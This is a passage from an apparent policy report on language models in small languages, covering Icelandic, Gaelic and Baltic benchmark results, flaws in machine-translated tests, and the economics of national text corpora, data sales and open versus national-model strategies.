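The Icelandic scores are older but show how much a model's skills can differ. On Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard*, as it stood in June 2025, the model with the highest average gave the correct inflected form 90.8% of the time. But it correctly judged whether a sentence contained an error only 71.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It scored 93.9% on science questions translated from English and 52.7 out of 100 on questions about Iceland. The questions about Iceland are harder because they are not multiple-choice, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

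Machine translation into Icelandic is good but still falls short of professional work. Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* that a human translator came first in a 2025 international contest, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They note that models still produce ungrammatical sentences and invented words in Icelandic. Miðeind's translation service therefore looks up key words in a dictionary before a model translates the text, then runs the result through a separate grammar corrector.

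Models generally understand a small language better than they write it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.4 BLEU when translating from Gaelic into English but only 53.2 in the other direction. BLEU scores for different languages are not strictly comparable, but Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same both ways, so the measure alone cannot explain Claude's gap. All these scores may be too high, because the texts come from a public podcast that publishes its transcripts in both languages, and the models could have trained on those translations.

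Reasoning carries over from English much more easily than idiom does. *Icelandic Math Eval* (Einarsson, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on 1,027 problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions held between 1984 and 2025. The models solved between 81% and 93% overall. Accuracy fell to 43% on the hardest problems and was 17.5 percentage points lower on problems with images. Neither difficulty has much to do with Icelandic, so more Icelandic text would probably not have helped.

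The Armenian results follow a similar pattern. Metric AI Lab's *ArmBench-LLM 1.0* (2026) includes Armenian university exams, apparently marked out of 20. The best models scored 18.75 in mathematics, 14.5 in Armenian history and 12.5 in Armenian literature. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average across all tasks, 0.635 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro with 0.617.

A model can score poorly on local knowledge in a small language even when it has the facts. Devine and colleagues asked the same questions about Gaelic culture in Gaelic and in English. DeepSeek R1 answered 75.5% correctly in English but only 58.3% in Gaelic, while the two Gemini 3 models did equally well in both languages. DeepSeek R1 evidently had many facts that it failed to use when asked in Gaelic, so improving its Gaelic matters more than adding text about Gaelic culture.

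### Newer and larger models can be worse

In 2025 Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still better at Icelandic than its successors, including Claude 4. They built their translation system on the older model, although it was close to retirement. Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026) reports a similar decline in Irish, where Claude 3.7 did worse than Claude 3.5 on many tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 has since reversed that decline and is now the best Claude model on the Irish leaderboard.

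Newer models from other developers have also scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on the Gaelic grammar test, below both GPT-5 (69.2%) and the older GPT-4o (50.0%), although it translated into Gaelic better than GPT-5 did. Devine and colleagues used the models' default settings, which can differ in how long a model reasons before answering, so the settings may explain part of the drop.

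One possible cause of such declines is that developers tune new models mainly on English, mathematics and code, and do not notice what happens to Icelandic. A country that tests each new model can at least report any decline to the developer and advise schools and public offices on which version to use.

Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model, also beats Gemini 3 Pro in Irish and Armenian. Údarás na Gaeltachta suggests that enlarging a model may improve its English but make it worse at small languages. The Gaelic results do not support this as a general rule, since Gemini 3 Pro was better than Gemini 3 Flash at grammar, and GPT-5 scored far higher than its smaller versions, GPT-5 Mini (47.5%) and GPT-5 Nano (36.7%). The larger model also did better in Sainz and colleagues' Basque experiments. The two Gemini models probably differ in post-training as well as size, and Google has not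 published enough about either model to separate the effects.

Price is a poor guide to how well a model handles a small language. Metric AI Lab spent $3.28 running all the Armenian tests with Gemini 3 Flash and $160.20 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which came second.

### Why many scores mislead

Some questions in machine-translated tests make no sense. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, three specialists in Icelandic linguistics and language technology checked a random tenth of each of 12 Icelandic tests, up to 250 questions per test and 1,736 in total. Each specialist rated every question as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The last category covered wrong answers and very poor translations.

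HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was the worst. None of the three raters judged any of its 250 sampled questions valid. In a translated test of academic subjects, less than 10% were valid, though the sample had only 28 questions. By contrast, the sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland, had no severely flawed questions.

Two Icelandic versions of ARC, an American school science test, show how much preparation affects the quality of a translated test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both. In the version used by EuroEval, a leaderboard for European languages, 20% of the questions were valid and 37% were severely flawed. One item consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In Miðeind's version, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. Miðeind replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, which usually works, but in a question about milk it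 turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson".

Tests supposedly translated by people can have similar faults. In the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test whose creators say they used no machine translation, one answer option translates the country Turkey as the word for the bird, a mistake no fluent translator would make.

Original Icelandic text can also produce bad questions if nobody who knows the language checks them. One grammar test takes sentences from parliamentary speeches, deletes a word or swaps two, and labels the result ungrammatical, but sometimes a sentence is still correct without the deleted word. Some of the sentences labelled correct are interrupted by a note that the speaker of parliament is ringing a bell.

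The specialists knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter, and their agreement was weak on three of the tests. They also did not measure how much the flaws change the ranking of models, and many flawed tests may still rank strong models above weak ones. Devine and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write their questions on Gaelic culture, and the top three models were the same as in the expert's grammar test, although the scores were higher.

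The bigger problem is that a high score on such a test is little evidence of good Icelandic. The best model on Miðeind's leaderboard scored 93.9% on translated science questions, many of them flawed, presumably because it knew the science from English and could guess what the clumsy Icelandic meant. The test also cannot separate two good models that score a point or two apart, because errors in the questions may account for the whole difference.

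The form of the questions matters too. When Einarsson and colleagues removed the answer options from their mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points. Options allow a model to guess or to work backwards from the answers. A simple correction for guessing is

$$s' = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

GPT-5 scores 73.5% in Irish and 69.2% in Gaelic, but these scores are not directly comparable. The Irish test offers pairs of sentences, so guessing gets about half right, while the Gaelic test has four options, so guessing gets about a quarter right. If the scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%, GPT-5 gets 47% in Irish and 59% in Gaelic. The tests may also differ in difficulty, so even the rescaled scores do not prove that GPT-5 is better at Gaelic.

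Some tests use another AI model to mark the answers. This works well enough for numerical answers in mathematics but less well for style and idiom. For *Qomhrá* (2025), a project to build an Irish-English model, native speakers and learners of Irish ranked the output of leading models differently from AI judges. The University of Tartu's *Help choose the best Estonian-speaking AI* describes a site that avoids this problem by letting the public compare two models' answers in Estonian, with a goal of at least 50,000 comparisons. Users can judge whether the Estonian sounds natural, but they may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one.

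An overall average can hide how well a model performs on the skill a reader cares about. The Estonian Language Institute's leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, covers six tests, including idioms, specialist terms and general knowledge. It averages each model's results over the tests it has taken, so a model that has taken only the easiest ones could rank too high. The institute publishes the number of tests each model has taken, so readers can leave out incomplete results. Safety behaviour also needs testing in each language, and the institute already includes a test of resistance to propaganda.

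The worst example of a misleading number may be the 63% of Estonian users said to get incorrect or distorted answers, which Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik attribute to "research" without naming a study. As worded, the claim is about users, not answers. Suppose that a model gets only 1% of its answers wrong and a user asks it 100 unrelated questions. The chance of at least one wrong answer is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

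The 63% figure could therefore describe a model that is right 99% of the time. A model that got 63% of all answers wrong would be nearly useless, which does not fit how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 played Hakimov and colleagues' games in Estonian. Without the original study, the figure should not be used as evidence of either high or low accuracy.

### Whether donated text caused the gains

Rising scores do not show that text from Iceland or Estonia made a difference, because models have also improved in languages for which no country is known to have given developers text. On the Gaelic grammar test, Google's score rose from 61.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's rose from 50.0% with GPT-4o to 69.2% with GPT-5. OpenAI does not list Gaelic among the 59 languages that ChatGPT officially supports.

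On a leaderboard for African languages from UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia, GPT-4.1 averaged 36.0 and GPT-5 averaged 50.0. If scores for Icelandic rose by a similar amount over the same period, most of that gain could have come from better training in general.

A developer may also have text that did not come from a government. Devine and colleagues think Google's models may do well in Gaelic partly because Google Translate has supported the language since 2016, which could have helped the company collect Gaelic data. Google does not publish what its models train on, so this is only a plausible guess.

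The Icelandic results show little sign of an advantage for OpenAI, which Iceland supplied with text. *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson, 2025) reports how 13 models, 11 of them tested in October 2024, did on 1,160 test items written by hand, mostly on grammar. GPT-4 Turbo, which according to Iceland's government had benefited from the country's text, scored 62.3%, while a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 scored 63.3%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 77.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the 2025 translation contest.

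The text may still have been useful. The 2023 model may already have benefited from the Icelandic volunteers' feedback, and a grammar test would not detect better knowledge of Iceland. Anthropic and Google could also have used Iceland's data, because much of it is openly licensed. Open release therefore makes the text's effect harder to measure, because no developer can be assumed to have trained its models without it.

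### How to measure the effect

The Baltic states would suit a comparison between languages because they have chosen different policies. Estonia has offered its corpus to global companies, while Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik describe Lithuania as sharing data selectively, mainly for projects that meet state needs. Latvia has concentrated on its own public platform for translation and speech. Researchers could test models from before and after a large Estonian release in all three languages and calculate

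$$\text{effect} = (E_1 - E_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

E is the Estonian score, C is the average of the Latvian and Lithuanian scores, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after. If E rose from 60 to 75 and C rose from 58 to 70, the estimated effect would be 15 − 12 = 3 points.

Comparing Estonian with Latvian and Lithuanian assumes that all three languages would have improved equally without the release of the Estonian text. Researchers could check whether the three languages' scores rose together over several earlier generations of models. They should also test Finnish, since any improvement there could help Estonian more than Latvian or Lithuanian. If one developer confirmed that it had used the Estonian text and another confirmed that it had not, comparing their models would be another check.

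Native speakers of each language would have to write questions on similar subjects and of similar difficulty, and other speakers would have to try them. The questions must also stay unpublished. Devine and colleagues withheld theirs so that web crawlers could not collect them for future training data. Testing a closed model still means sending the questions to its developer, so the contract should forbid it from training on them.

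The test would need to be large. With 1,000 questions per language and scores around 70%, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. In a comparison with a single language, the combined standard error would be about 2.9 points if the errors were independent, so only an effect of nearly 6 points or more would stand out from chance. Asking the same questions before and after should reduce the error somewhat, but a gain of one or two points would still be hard to detect. Institutions should also test models when they come out and keep the answers, because nobody can test a model after the company retires it.

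A national library could get more direct evidence by randomly choosing a tenth of the scanned books that are not available elsewhere and leaving them out of a release. Researchers would write questions about facts found only in the released books or only in the withheld ones. If later models did clearly better on the released books, the release would be the likely cause, even if the developer said nothing about its training data. The library could release the withheld books after the test. This method would work for facts but not for grammar, because a model can learn the same case endings from any of the books.

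## Who pays, who gains and why the data is undersupplied

A government has to pay for a national dataset long before anyone can test whether it has improved a model. Companies could prepare the text themselves, and for large languages they do. For a small language, one company's extra revenue may not cover the cost, even if the total benefit to everyone is greater than the cost.

### One corpus for every developer

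Once an institute has cleaned a corpus, Google, OpenAI and a student in Tartu can all train on it without leaving less for the others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) calls such goods nonrival and contrasts data with an hour of an accountant's time, which is gone once a client has used it.

The owner can restrict access to a dataset before releasing it but can do little to restrict it afterwards. Even text that isn't public may be used for training. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) found signs that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on non-public books from the publisher O'Reilly, although the sample was small and the finding is preliminary.

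In the 1950s the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good, such as a released corpus, a society should supply. In words, it should keep adding to the good until the benefit of one more unit, summed over everyone who uses it, equals the cost of that unit. In symbols,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} MB_i(Q) = MC(Q)$$

Here Q is the amount of the good, measured, for example, in millions of words of clean text, MB_i is what one more unit is worth to user i, n is the number of users and MC is the cost of that extra unit. For an ordinary good like bread, each buyer compares the price only with their own benefit, because nobody else can eat the same loaf.

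The contract for Lithuania's new general corpus was worth €5.1 million, according to the VDU SITTI Institute, a research institute at Vytautas Magnus University. The finished corpus has 3.9 billion words, as CLARIN-LT reports in *Successful Completion of an Inter-Institutional Project*. That is about €1,300 per million words, but the money also paid for two language models and some software.

At that rate, another 100 million words would cost €130,000. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers would each gain €20,000 from the text and the country's residents would together gain €100,000. The total benefit would be €200,000, so the text is worth preparing. But no developer will spend €130,000 to gain €20,000, and each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. A state can solve this by paying for the text out of taxes.

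Companies that already have useful data may also keep it to themselves. Jones and Tonetti show that a firm may hoard data because selling it could help a rival replace the firm, even when society would gain from wider use. Their model is about data that consumers generate, such as driving records, but the Estonian publishers who closed their archives are in a similar position. A developer that has cleaned its own Icelandic corpus is too, and if it does not share the corpus, the next developer has to repeat the work.

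### When a developer acts alone

A small model shows how the number of speakers affects a developer's decision. Preparing a language's text costs P, whether the language has 400,000 speakers or 5 million, because a model needs about as much text to learn either one. Integrating the text costs the developer a further I for legal checks, engineering, testing and computing time. If the better model earns the developer g per speaker and there are n speakers, the developer will

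- prepare the text itself if gn > P + I;
- use the text only if someone else prepares it, if I < gn < P + I;
- ignore even free text if gn < I.

The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. In this example, preparation costs $3 million and integration costs $1 million. Each speaker brings the developer $1 in extra profit before these costs, and each resident gains $10 beyond what they pay.

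| Speakers | Developer's gain | Left after preparing and integrating | Left if the text is free | Residents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 0.4 | −3.6 | −0.6 | 4 |
| 1.3 million | 1.3 | −2.7 | 0.3 | 13 |
| 5 million | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 50 |

If a language has 5 million speakers, the developer prepares the text without government help. With 1.3 million speakers, the developer would lose money by preparing the text but make a small profit if it got the text for free. The government would spend $3 million to provide it, and residents would gain $13 million.

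For a language with 400,000 speakers, the developer would still be $0.6 million short even if it got the text for free. The government could cover this shortfall too, but it would then spend $3.6 million to gain $4 million, leaving a net benefit of only $0.4 million. It could also do some of the developer's work more cheaply, as Iceland did when its volunteers corrected GPT-4's answers and Miðeind supplied tests and advice on tokenisers.

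The model leaves out what OpenAI gained by using Icelandic as a test case. That gain made the work worth more to the company than the revenue from Icelanders.

The gains in the table are also only those that the new text adds, which matters a lot now that frontier models handle many small languages fairly well without any known donation. An Estonian who already pays for ChatGPT brings OpenAI no extra revenue when the model gets better at Estonian case endings. The true gain per speaker could therefore be far below $1 for the developer and $10 for the resident, and it probably shrinks as models get better at learning from other languages.

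Free text can be worthwhile even for the largest of the three languages. If three developers each prepared the same text, they would spend $9 million in total, while one public corpus would cost $3 million. But the saving would go to companies, most of them foreign, that would have done the work anyway, so taxpayers might reasonably object.

### What countries spend

Norway pays NOK 45 million a year for newspaper text, or about NOK 8 per resident. Iceland's steering group proposed spending at least ISK 200 million a year on the country's whole language technology programme, or about ISK 500 per resident. The difference fits the model, since a small population has to divide a similar bill among fewer people.

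Figures for other countries need more care because they often cover different things. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reported in January that Slovakia had spent about €30,000 a year on its national corpus since 2002, while Estonia was investing close to €1 million a year in language resources and Lithuania almost €10 million. Spain had allocated €1 billion over five years.

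The Estonian figure looks low. In *Eesti keel ja eestlus* (2025), Estonia's finance ministry (Rahandusministeerium) budgets about €5 million for language infrastructure and technology in 2026. That category is probably broader than Kayser-Bril's, since infrastructure can include dictionaries and other work that has little to do with AI.

The Lithuanian figure is about right. The Ministry of the Economy and Innovation's page *Artificial intelligence*, last updated in September 2025, gives a total of €26 million for 16 projects, or close to €9 million a year over about three years. The projects range from text collections to speech recognition, and Utka (2026), who led the consortium that built the general corpus, notes that all the results must be open and free of charge. One project, a set of question-answer pairs for training chatbots, has a budget of €770,000, according to L24's *EUR 2.45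 million for artificial intelligence projects on Lithuanian language resources*. That is about 15% of the price of the general corpus and its models, but it is certain to buy far less text, because people have to write or check each pair.

Slovakia spends much more than that €30,000 on AI for its language. In 2025 the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies won a €14 million EU grant, which the Slovak government is to match (Ekonomika DNES, *Kempelen Institute of IT won a grant for artificial intelligence center*, 2025). The institute's goals include tools against disinformation as well as a large Slovak model, so only part of the money is for language.

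Spain's billion-euro figure is the least comparable. *Strategic projects for economic recovery and transformation (PERTE)* (2025), an entry in an OECD policy database, says the plan also covers matters beyond AI. Revista Poble puts the planned investment at €1.1 billion and reports that language officials from Valencia, Catalonia and the Balearic Islands objected because only 2.7% was meant for official languages other than Castilian. That share would be about €30 million. Spain's official gazette, BOE (2026), records a more specific sum of €8.43 million, authorised in August 2024 for ALIA, a project to build Spanish language models.

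Slovenia is closer in size to the Baltic states. Its government's *Izhodišča za posvet o nadaljnjem razvoju jezikovnih virih in tehnologij* (GOV.SI) lists about €3.4 million in co-financing for a language-model project that runs from 2023 to 2026.

| Country | Public money | What it covers | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | NOK 45 million a year | Licence for newspaper text | NOK 8 a year |
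| Iceland | ISK 200 million a year (proposed) | Language technology programme | ISK 500 a year |
| Estonia | €5 million in 2026 | Language infrastructure and technology | €4 a year |
| Lithuania | €26 million in total | 16 language-data projects | €9 in total |
| Slovenia | €3.4 million in total | Language-model project | €1.60 in total |
| Slovakia | €30,000 a year | National corpus only | Under €0.01 a year |
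| Spain | €1.1 billion planned | Language plan, including matters beyond AI | €22 in total |

Much of this money comes from the EU, whose temporary recovery fund pays for Lithuania's projects and contributes to ALIA. *Enabling an Open-Source AI Ecosystem as a Building Block for Public AI* (Odrozek, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) warns that open datasets earn no revenue and so depend on short-term grants and volunteers. Such grants are easier to get for building a corpus than for maintaining it, although someone has to add new text and remove withdrawn works every year.

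### What a country could earn by selling

Ministers who object to giving text to rich companies could charge for it instead, as publishers in large languages do. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists 24 major deals made by 2025. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*, more than $250 million over five years. Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, OpenAI pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith at least $16 million a year, and Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20 to $25 million a year.

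These four deals come to about $150 million a year, or about 10 cents for each of the world's roughly 1.5 billion English speakers. At the same rate, text in Estonian would earn $130,000 a year, less than 3% of what Estonia has budgeted for language infrastructure and technology. The comparison is crude because the list leaves out secret deals and anything after 2025, and some of the payments cover using current news in answers as well as training. But even ten times as much would be less than 30% of Estonia's budget.

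The model gives a more exact limit. A developer will not pay more than it gains after integrating the text, or more than it would cost to prepare the text itself:

$$p_{\max} = \min(P,\ gn - I)$$

For a language with 5 million speakers, a developer would pay at most $3 million, which would cover the cost of preparing the dataset. With 1.3 million speakers, the maximum is $0.3 million, a tenth of the cost. With 400,000 speakers, that maximum is negative, so the country would have to pay the developer. Selling to several developers would bring in more, but they would compete for the same speakers, so each would gain less than assumed in the table.

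A developer can also do without licensed Estonian text, because it already has text crawled from the web. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that free public datasets hold down the price of private ones. English-language publishers have a further advantage, because a buyer may be paying partly to avoid a lawsuit in an American court. Denmark's publishers negotiated together and still failed to reach an agreement with OpenAI.

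It is hard even to agree on what the text is worth. A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, but examining it means having a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. A national institute could reduce the problem by sharing a random sample.

The main cost of charging is the risk that the developer refuses and residents get a worse model. Let p be the price, B the residents' gain and q the probability that the developer walks away. Charging is better than giving the text away only if

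$$(1 - q)\,p > q\,B$$

In the example with 1.3 million speakers, B is $13 million. At a price of $0.2 million, charging is worthwhile only if the risk of refusal is below about 1.5%. The limit is higher if residents can easily switch to another model that uses the text, or if the text adds less than the example assumes. If B were $1 million, the government could accept a risk of almost 17%.

Exclusive rights would sell for a higher price because they would give the buyer an advantage over its rivals. But the rivals' models would then be worse at Estonian for everyone who uses them, which defeats the purpose of collecting the text.

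Jones and Tonetti offer some support for selling data. In their model, the outcome is close to the best possible when consumers own their data and sell it to every interested firm. But this depends on firms being willing to pay and on sales being cheap to arrange, and both conditions hold better for English than for Estonian.

A state can also pay its authors in full and still give developers the text for free, if the authors agree to those terms. This would probably cost more than Norway's arrangement, because authors would give up control of the text itself.

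Odrozek and colleagues mention a way to charge for services instead of the data itself. Wikimedia Enterprise, run by the foundation behind Wikipedia, sells companies structured access to the encyclopedia's data, while the content stays free. A language institute could likewise publish its corpus for developers to use freely and charge for fast updates, custom formats or help from its staff.

### Results, credits and open weights

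If a country gives up on cash, the cheapest return it could ask the developer for is information, such as test scores with and without the corpus, or at least confirmation that the developer used the text. This would help Estonia decide what to collect next, and other countries could learn from the results too. The developer would mainly object that the comparison reveals something about its training data.

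A developer could also pay in credits for using its models. OpenAI pays News Corp partly this way. If a dollar's worth of credits costs 40 cents to supply (an invented figure), the developer in the example could offer $0.5 million in credits for $0.2 million. A government could use them in schools or public offices. But Oderinwale and Kazlauskas warn that credits tie the recipient to the supplier, because switching becomes expensive once other systems depend on its models. A ministry should therefore prefer credits that it can spend on several services, and it shouldn't build anything that works with only one company's model.

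Open weights would be worth the most to a country, because its universities and companies could keep improving the model and nobody could withdraw it. But a company that sells access to closed models would lose far more by releasing its weights than it would gain from the country's text. No developer will open a frontier model in return for 0.1% of its training data. The request makes sense only for companies that release their weights anyway, and the country would probably have got those weights for free.

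A government can't impose these conditions on text it has already published under an open licence. It can still bargain with what is scarce, such as its linguists' time, unpublished test questions and early access to new collections. Iceland, for example, could offer help from Miðeind's staff only to developers who publish their results, while leaving the text open to all.

### Who gains and who may lose

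Residents gain most if they speak little English. Iceland's government expects particular benefits for children, who could watch foreign videos with automatic translation, and for people with disabilities, who could use tools that describe images or simplify text. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs also notes that second-language speakers make up 18% of the population, and better translation would give them access to services now available only in Icelandic. The gain is smaller in countries where many people are comfortable in English. For this reason, Russo, Mollins and Rispal doubt, in an OECD chapter on Estonia, that small economies need to develop models in their own languages, though their argument is about building models rather than sharing text.

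Companies gain if they can use AI in their customers' language. Russo and colleagues report that 23.4% of Estonian enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from around 14% a year earlier, and that generating text or speech was the most common use. Iceland's ministry compares a firm's choice of language to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. A company saves money by switching its internal systems to English, but if every company does so, Icelandic disappears from much of working life. A model that works well in Icelandic makes it cheaper for companies to keep using the language.

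Public services can use the same models for chatbots, transcripts and plain summaries. Estonia has already given 20,000 upper-secondary pupils access to AI tools, including an Estonian version of ChatGPT that guides them towards an answer without giving it directly. A mistake in its Estonian would reach a large share of Estonians in that age group.

Developers get text they don't have to clean themselves. The largest ones gain relatively little, since they can afford to prepare their own. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* argues that a shared, cleaned corpus could help smaller firms train models without proprietary data. A start-up in Tallinn, for example, may be unable to train a model without a free corpus.

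The same start-up may lose its main advantage, its better knowledge of Estonian than foreign competitors have. Miðeind sells an Icelandic translation service that runs on a frontier model, so better frontier models could improve the service or replace it. Local companies that build products on foreign models will probably gain from open data, while those that compete directly with the models may not survive.

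Translators face a clearer risk. Better text improves machine translation, and customers may then pay translators only to correct the output. Publishers may lose readers to chatbots that paraphrase the news. Direct deals do little for the people who wrote the text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only 7 of the 24 deals paid the original creators. One exception is *Le Monde*, which gives its journalists 25% of the revenue from its AI deals.

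None of this is a measured economic benefit. Russo and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, but that is a forecast for AI in general. Biga's large figures for the EU are also forecasts, and they concern copyright rules, not national datasets. Iceland's and Lithuania's programme accounts describe the data and tools produced, but do not estimate any savings of time or money.

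At an assumed labour cost of €20 an hour, the benefit would match Estonia's €5 million a year if the national corpus saved 250,000 hours annually, or only about 11 minutes per resident. It is harder to show that the corpus saved that time, and that a model trained only on crawled Estonian would not have saved as much. A ministry could test this by timing two groups of officials on the same tasks, one using a model trained with the corpus and the other using a model trained without it. Using open-weight models would let it run the test without waiting for a frontier developer to cooperate.

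### Sharing the work between countries

Small countries duplicate one another's work. Each writes its own filters, licences and tests, and each asks the same few companies for attention. In September 2024 Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs proposed an international project to share this work. It would include

- guidelines for finding and licensing text;
- an open repository of text and example answers in many small languages, in standard formats;
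- a regularly updated set of benchmarks with a public leaderboard, and separate tests for bias and offensive output;
- grants for research.

A repository could do more than save each country some money. Suppose that of the $1 million a developer spends on integrating a language, $0.7 million goes on things it could do once for a whole collection, such as reviewing a standard licence and writing software to read a standard format. Only $0.3 million is specific to each language. For k languages with 400,000 speakers each, the developer profits if

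$$0.4k > 0.7 + 0.3k$$

In this invented example, a developer profits from integrating languages that share a data format if there are at least eight of them. Ten would bring in $4 million and cost $3.7 million to integrate, whereas any one alone would lose the developer $0.6 million. The shared format therefore gives the developer a reason to include languages it would otherwise ignore.

Shared benchmarks would have a similar effect. A developer is more likely to run one set of tests covering thirty languages than thirty sets that each use different software. The ministry hopes companies will routinely publish the results with each new model, which would put pressure on developers that neglect small languages.

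Every country would benefit from the repository's tools and standards whether or not it had paid for them, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay. The same problem makes the text scarce. Iceland's proposal calls on AI companies, governments and bodies such as UNESCO to lead the project together, but it sets no budget or rule for dividing the costs. Odrozek and colleagues suggest that companies benefiting from open datasets should contribute to their upkeep. This would work better for the repository than for the benchmarks, because a developer that helps pay for a benchmark also has an interest in its results.

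European countries already cooperate through ALT-EDIC, a language technology alliance that aims to build shared infrastructure for large models in European languages. Spain, which holds its vice-presidency, approved a contribution of €292,500 in July 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno aprueba una contribución al Consorcio de Infraestructuras Digitales Europeas*, 2026). That is about 3.5% of the €8.43 million Spain authorised for ALIA.

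## Open release, controlled access or a national model

Countries that share tools and benchmarks still have to decide who gets their text. Estonia offers its text to every developer. Lithuania and Latvia keep more control over theirs and concentrate on tools for their own public services, while Norway and the Netherlands train national models. Most of these countries combine the approaches.

### What each strategy buys

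Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik describe Estonia's policy as sovereignty through accessibility and its two neighbours' policies as sovereignty through control. Estonian officials concluded that the country could not build a competitor to the global models and should instead make sure those models learn Estonian. This costs little, because linguists need the national corpus anyway, and Estonians benefit through products they already use. But the state has no control over what developers do with the text.

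Latvia runs Hugo.lv, a public platform that translates documents and websites, transcribes speech and reads text aloud. Users' data stays on state infrastructure, so an official can translate a confidential letter without sending it to a foreign company. But the state has to keep improving the service as commercial translation gets better every year.

Lithuania pays for tools that meet particular public needs, such as detecting disinformation. Getting public institutions to use such tools may be harder than supplying them. The country's audit office estimated in July 2025 that full automation with AI could cut civil servants' workload by up to 30%, but only 15% of public institutions were using AI.

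The Baltic states differ less than these labels suggest. Lithuania's EU-funded corpus must be open and free of charge, while publishers' opt-outs may bar companies from using more than half of Estonia's. A careful developer could get more usable text from Lithuania than from Estonia.

Brygfjeld, who advises the National Library of Norway on AI, asks whether Norway should depend entirely on technology companies in other parts of the world. A national model reduces that dependence. It can also be trained on text that the owners would not give to a foreign company, such as the newspapers used for the Norwegian and Dutch models. The state has to pay for licences, computing and staff, and then pay again when the model becomes outdated.

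### Objections to open release

*Estonian and big tech*, published by The European Correspondent, reports that critics of Estonia's offer to Meta feared the country could lose control over its language and culture by relying on large technology companies. But Estonians already rely on these companies, and would do so whether or not the state released its corpus. Withholding the corpus would only make the models they use somewhat worse at Estonian. The objection is stronger when a ministry builds its services around one foreign model, but the ministry can avoid doing that.

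The same critics warned that global companies might benefit most. This is probably wrong, since most of the gain from a better model in a small language goes to the people who speak that language. Authors may lose sales, but the state can compensate them.

A more serious complaint is that the country gets no right to the finished model. If the developer keeps the weights closed, Estonian researchers cannot examine the model, correct it or run it themselves. But makers of open-weight models can also use an open corpus, and so can anyone who wants to adapt such a model. Dorkin and colleagues adapted Llama by training it further on the corpus that Estonia had offered to Meta. This approach works only as long as companies keep releasing good open-weight models.

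No developer promises to keep supporting a language, and some newer models have been worse at Icelandic or Gaelic than the ones they replaced. Withholding text would not have prevented this, and an open corpus at least stays available to the next developer. A country that wants a firm assurance of continued support needs a contract or a model it can run itself.

Some local companies would also prefer to keep national text away from their foreign rivals. That could backfire. The Latvian company Tilde trained its 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages mainly on open web corpora such as HPLT and FineWeb2 (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*), which it could not have done if everyone had kept their text for local firms. Withholding a corpus also protects a start-up only against rivals that have no other source, and the largest developers have plenty of crawled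 text. A local firm's own customer questions and corrected answers are much harder to replace, and an open national corpus need not include them.

### National models on the same tests as larger ones

TildeOpen writes well in Latvian and Estonian, two of its smaller languages. Bergmanis and colleagues had two professional editors per language mark the errors in texts by three models. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, compared with about three for EuroLLM, another European model, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. In Estonian, it made a little over half as many errors as EuroLLM and less than a third as many as Gemma 2. The sample was small, at 2,000 to 4,000 words per model in each language, and Gemma 2 dates from 2024.

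This is partly because Tilde gave the smaller languages more weight. It repeated their text up to 2.5 times and sampled languages evenly at the beginning and end of training. It also adjusted its tokeniser until the same content took a similar number of tokens in each of its main languages.

TildeOpen does worse than Gemma 2 on tests of knowledge, though. It answered 66.6% of questions from national school exams correctly, compared with 71.2% for Gemma 2. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* reports a similar result for the centre's Norwegian version of Mistral 7B. That version scored 47.2 on knowledge of the language, up from 23.4 for the original, but its score for knowledge of Norway and the world fell from 43.5 to 39.5.

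Comparisons with closed frontier models are less common. Bergmanis and colleagues include only one such model, GPT-4.1, and compare it only in translation. The table shows average COMET scores for translation from each language into many others. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality, and higher scores are better.

| Translating from | GPT-4.1 | TildeOpen | EuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
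| English | 0.865 | 0.843 | 0.834 |
| Polish | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.826 |
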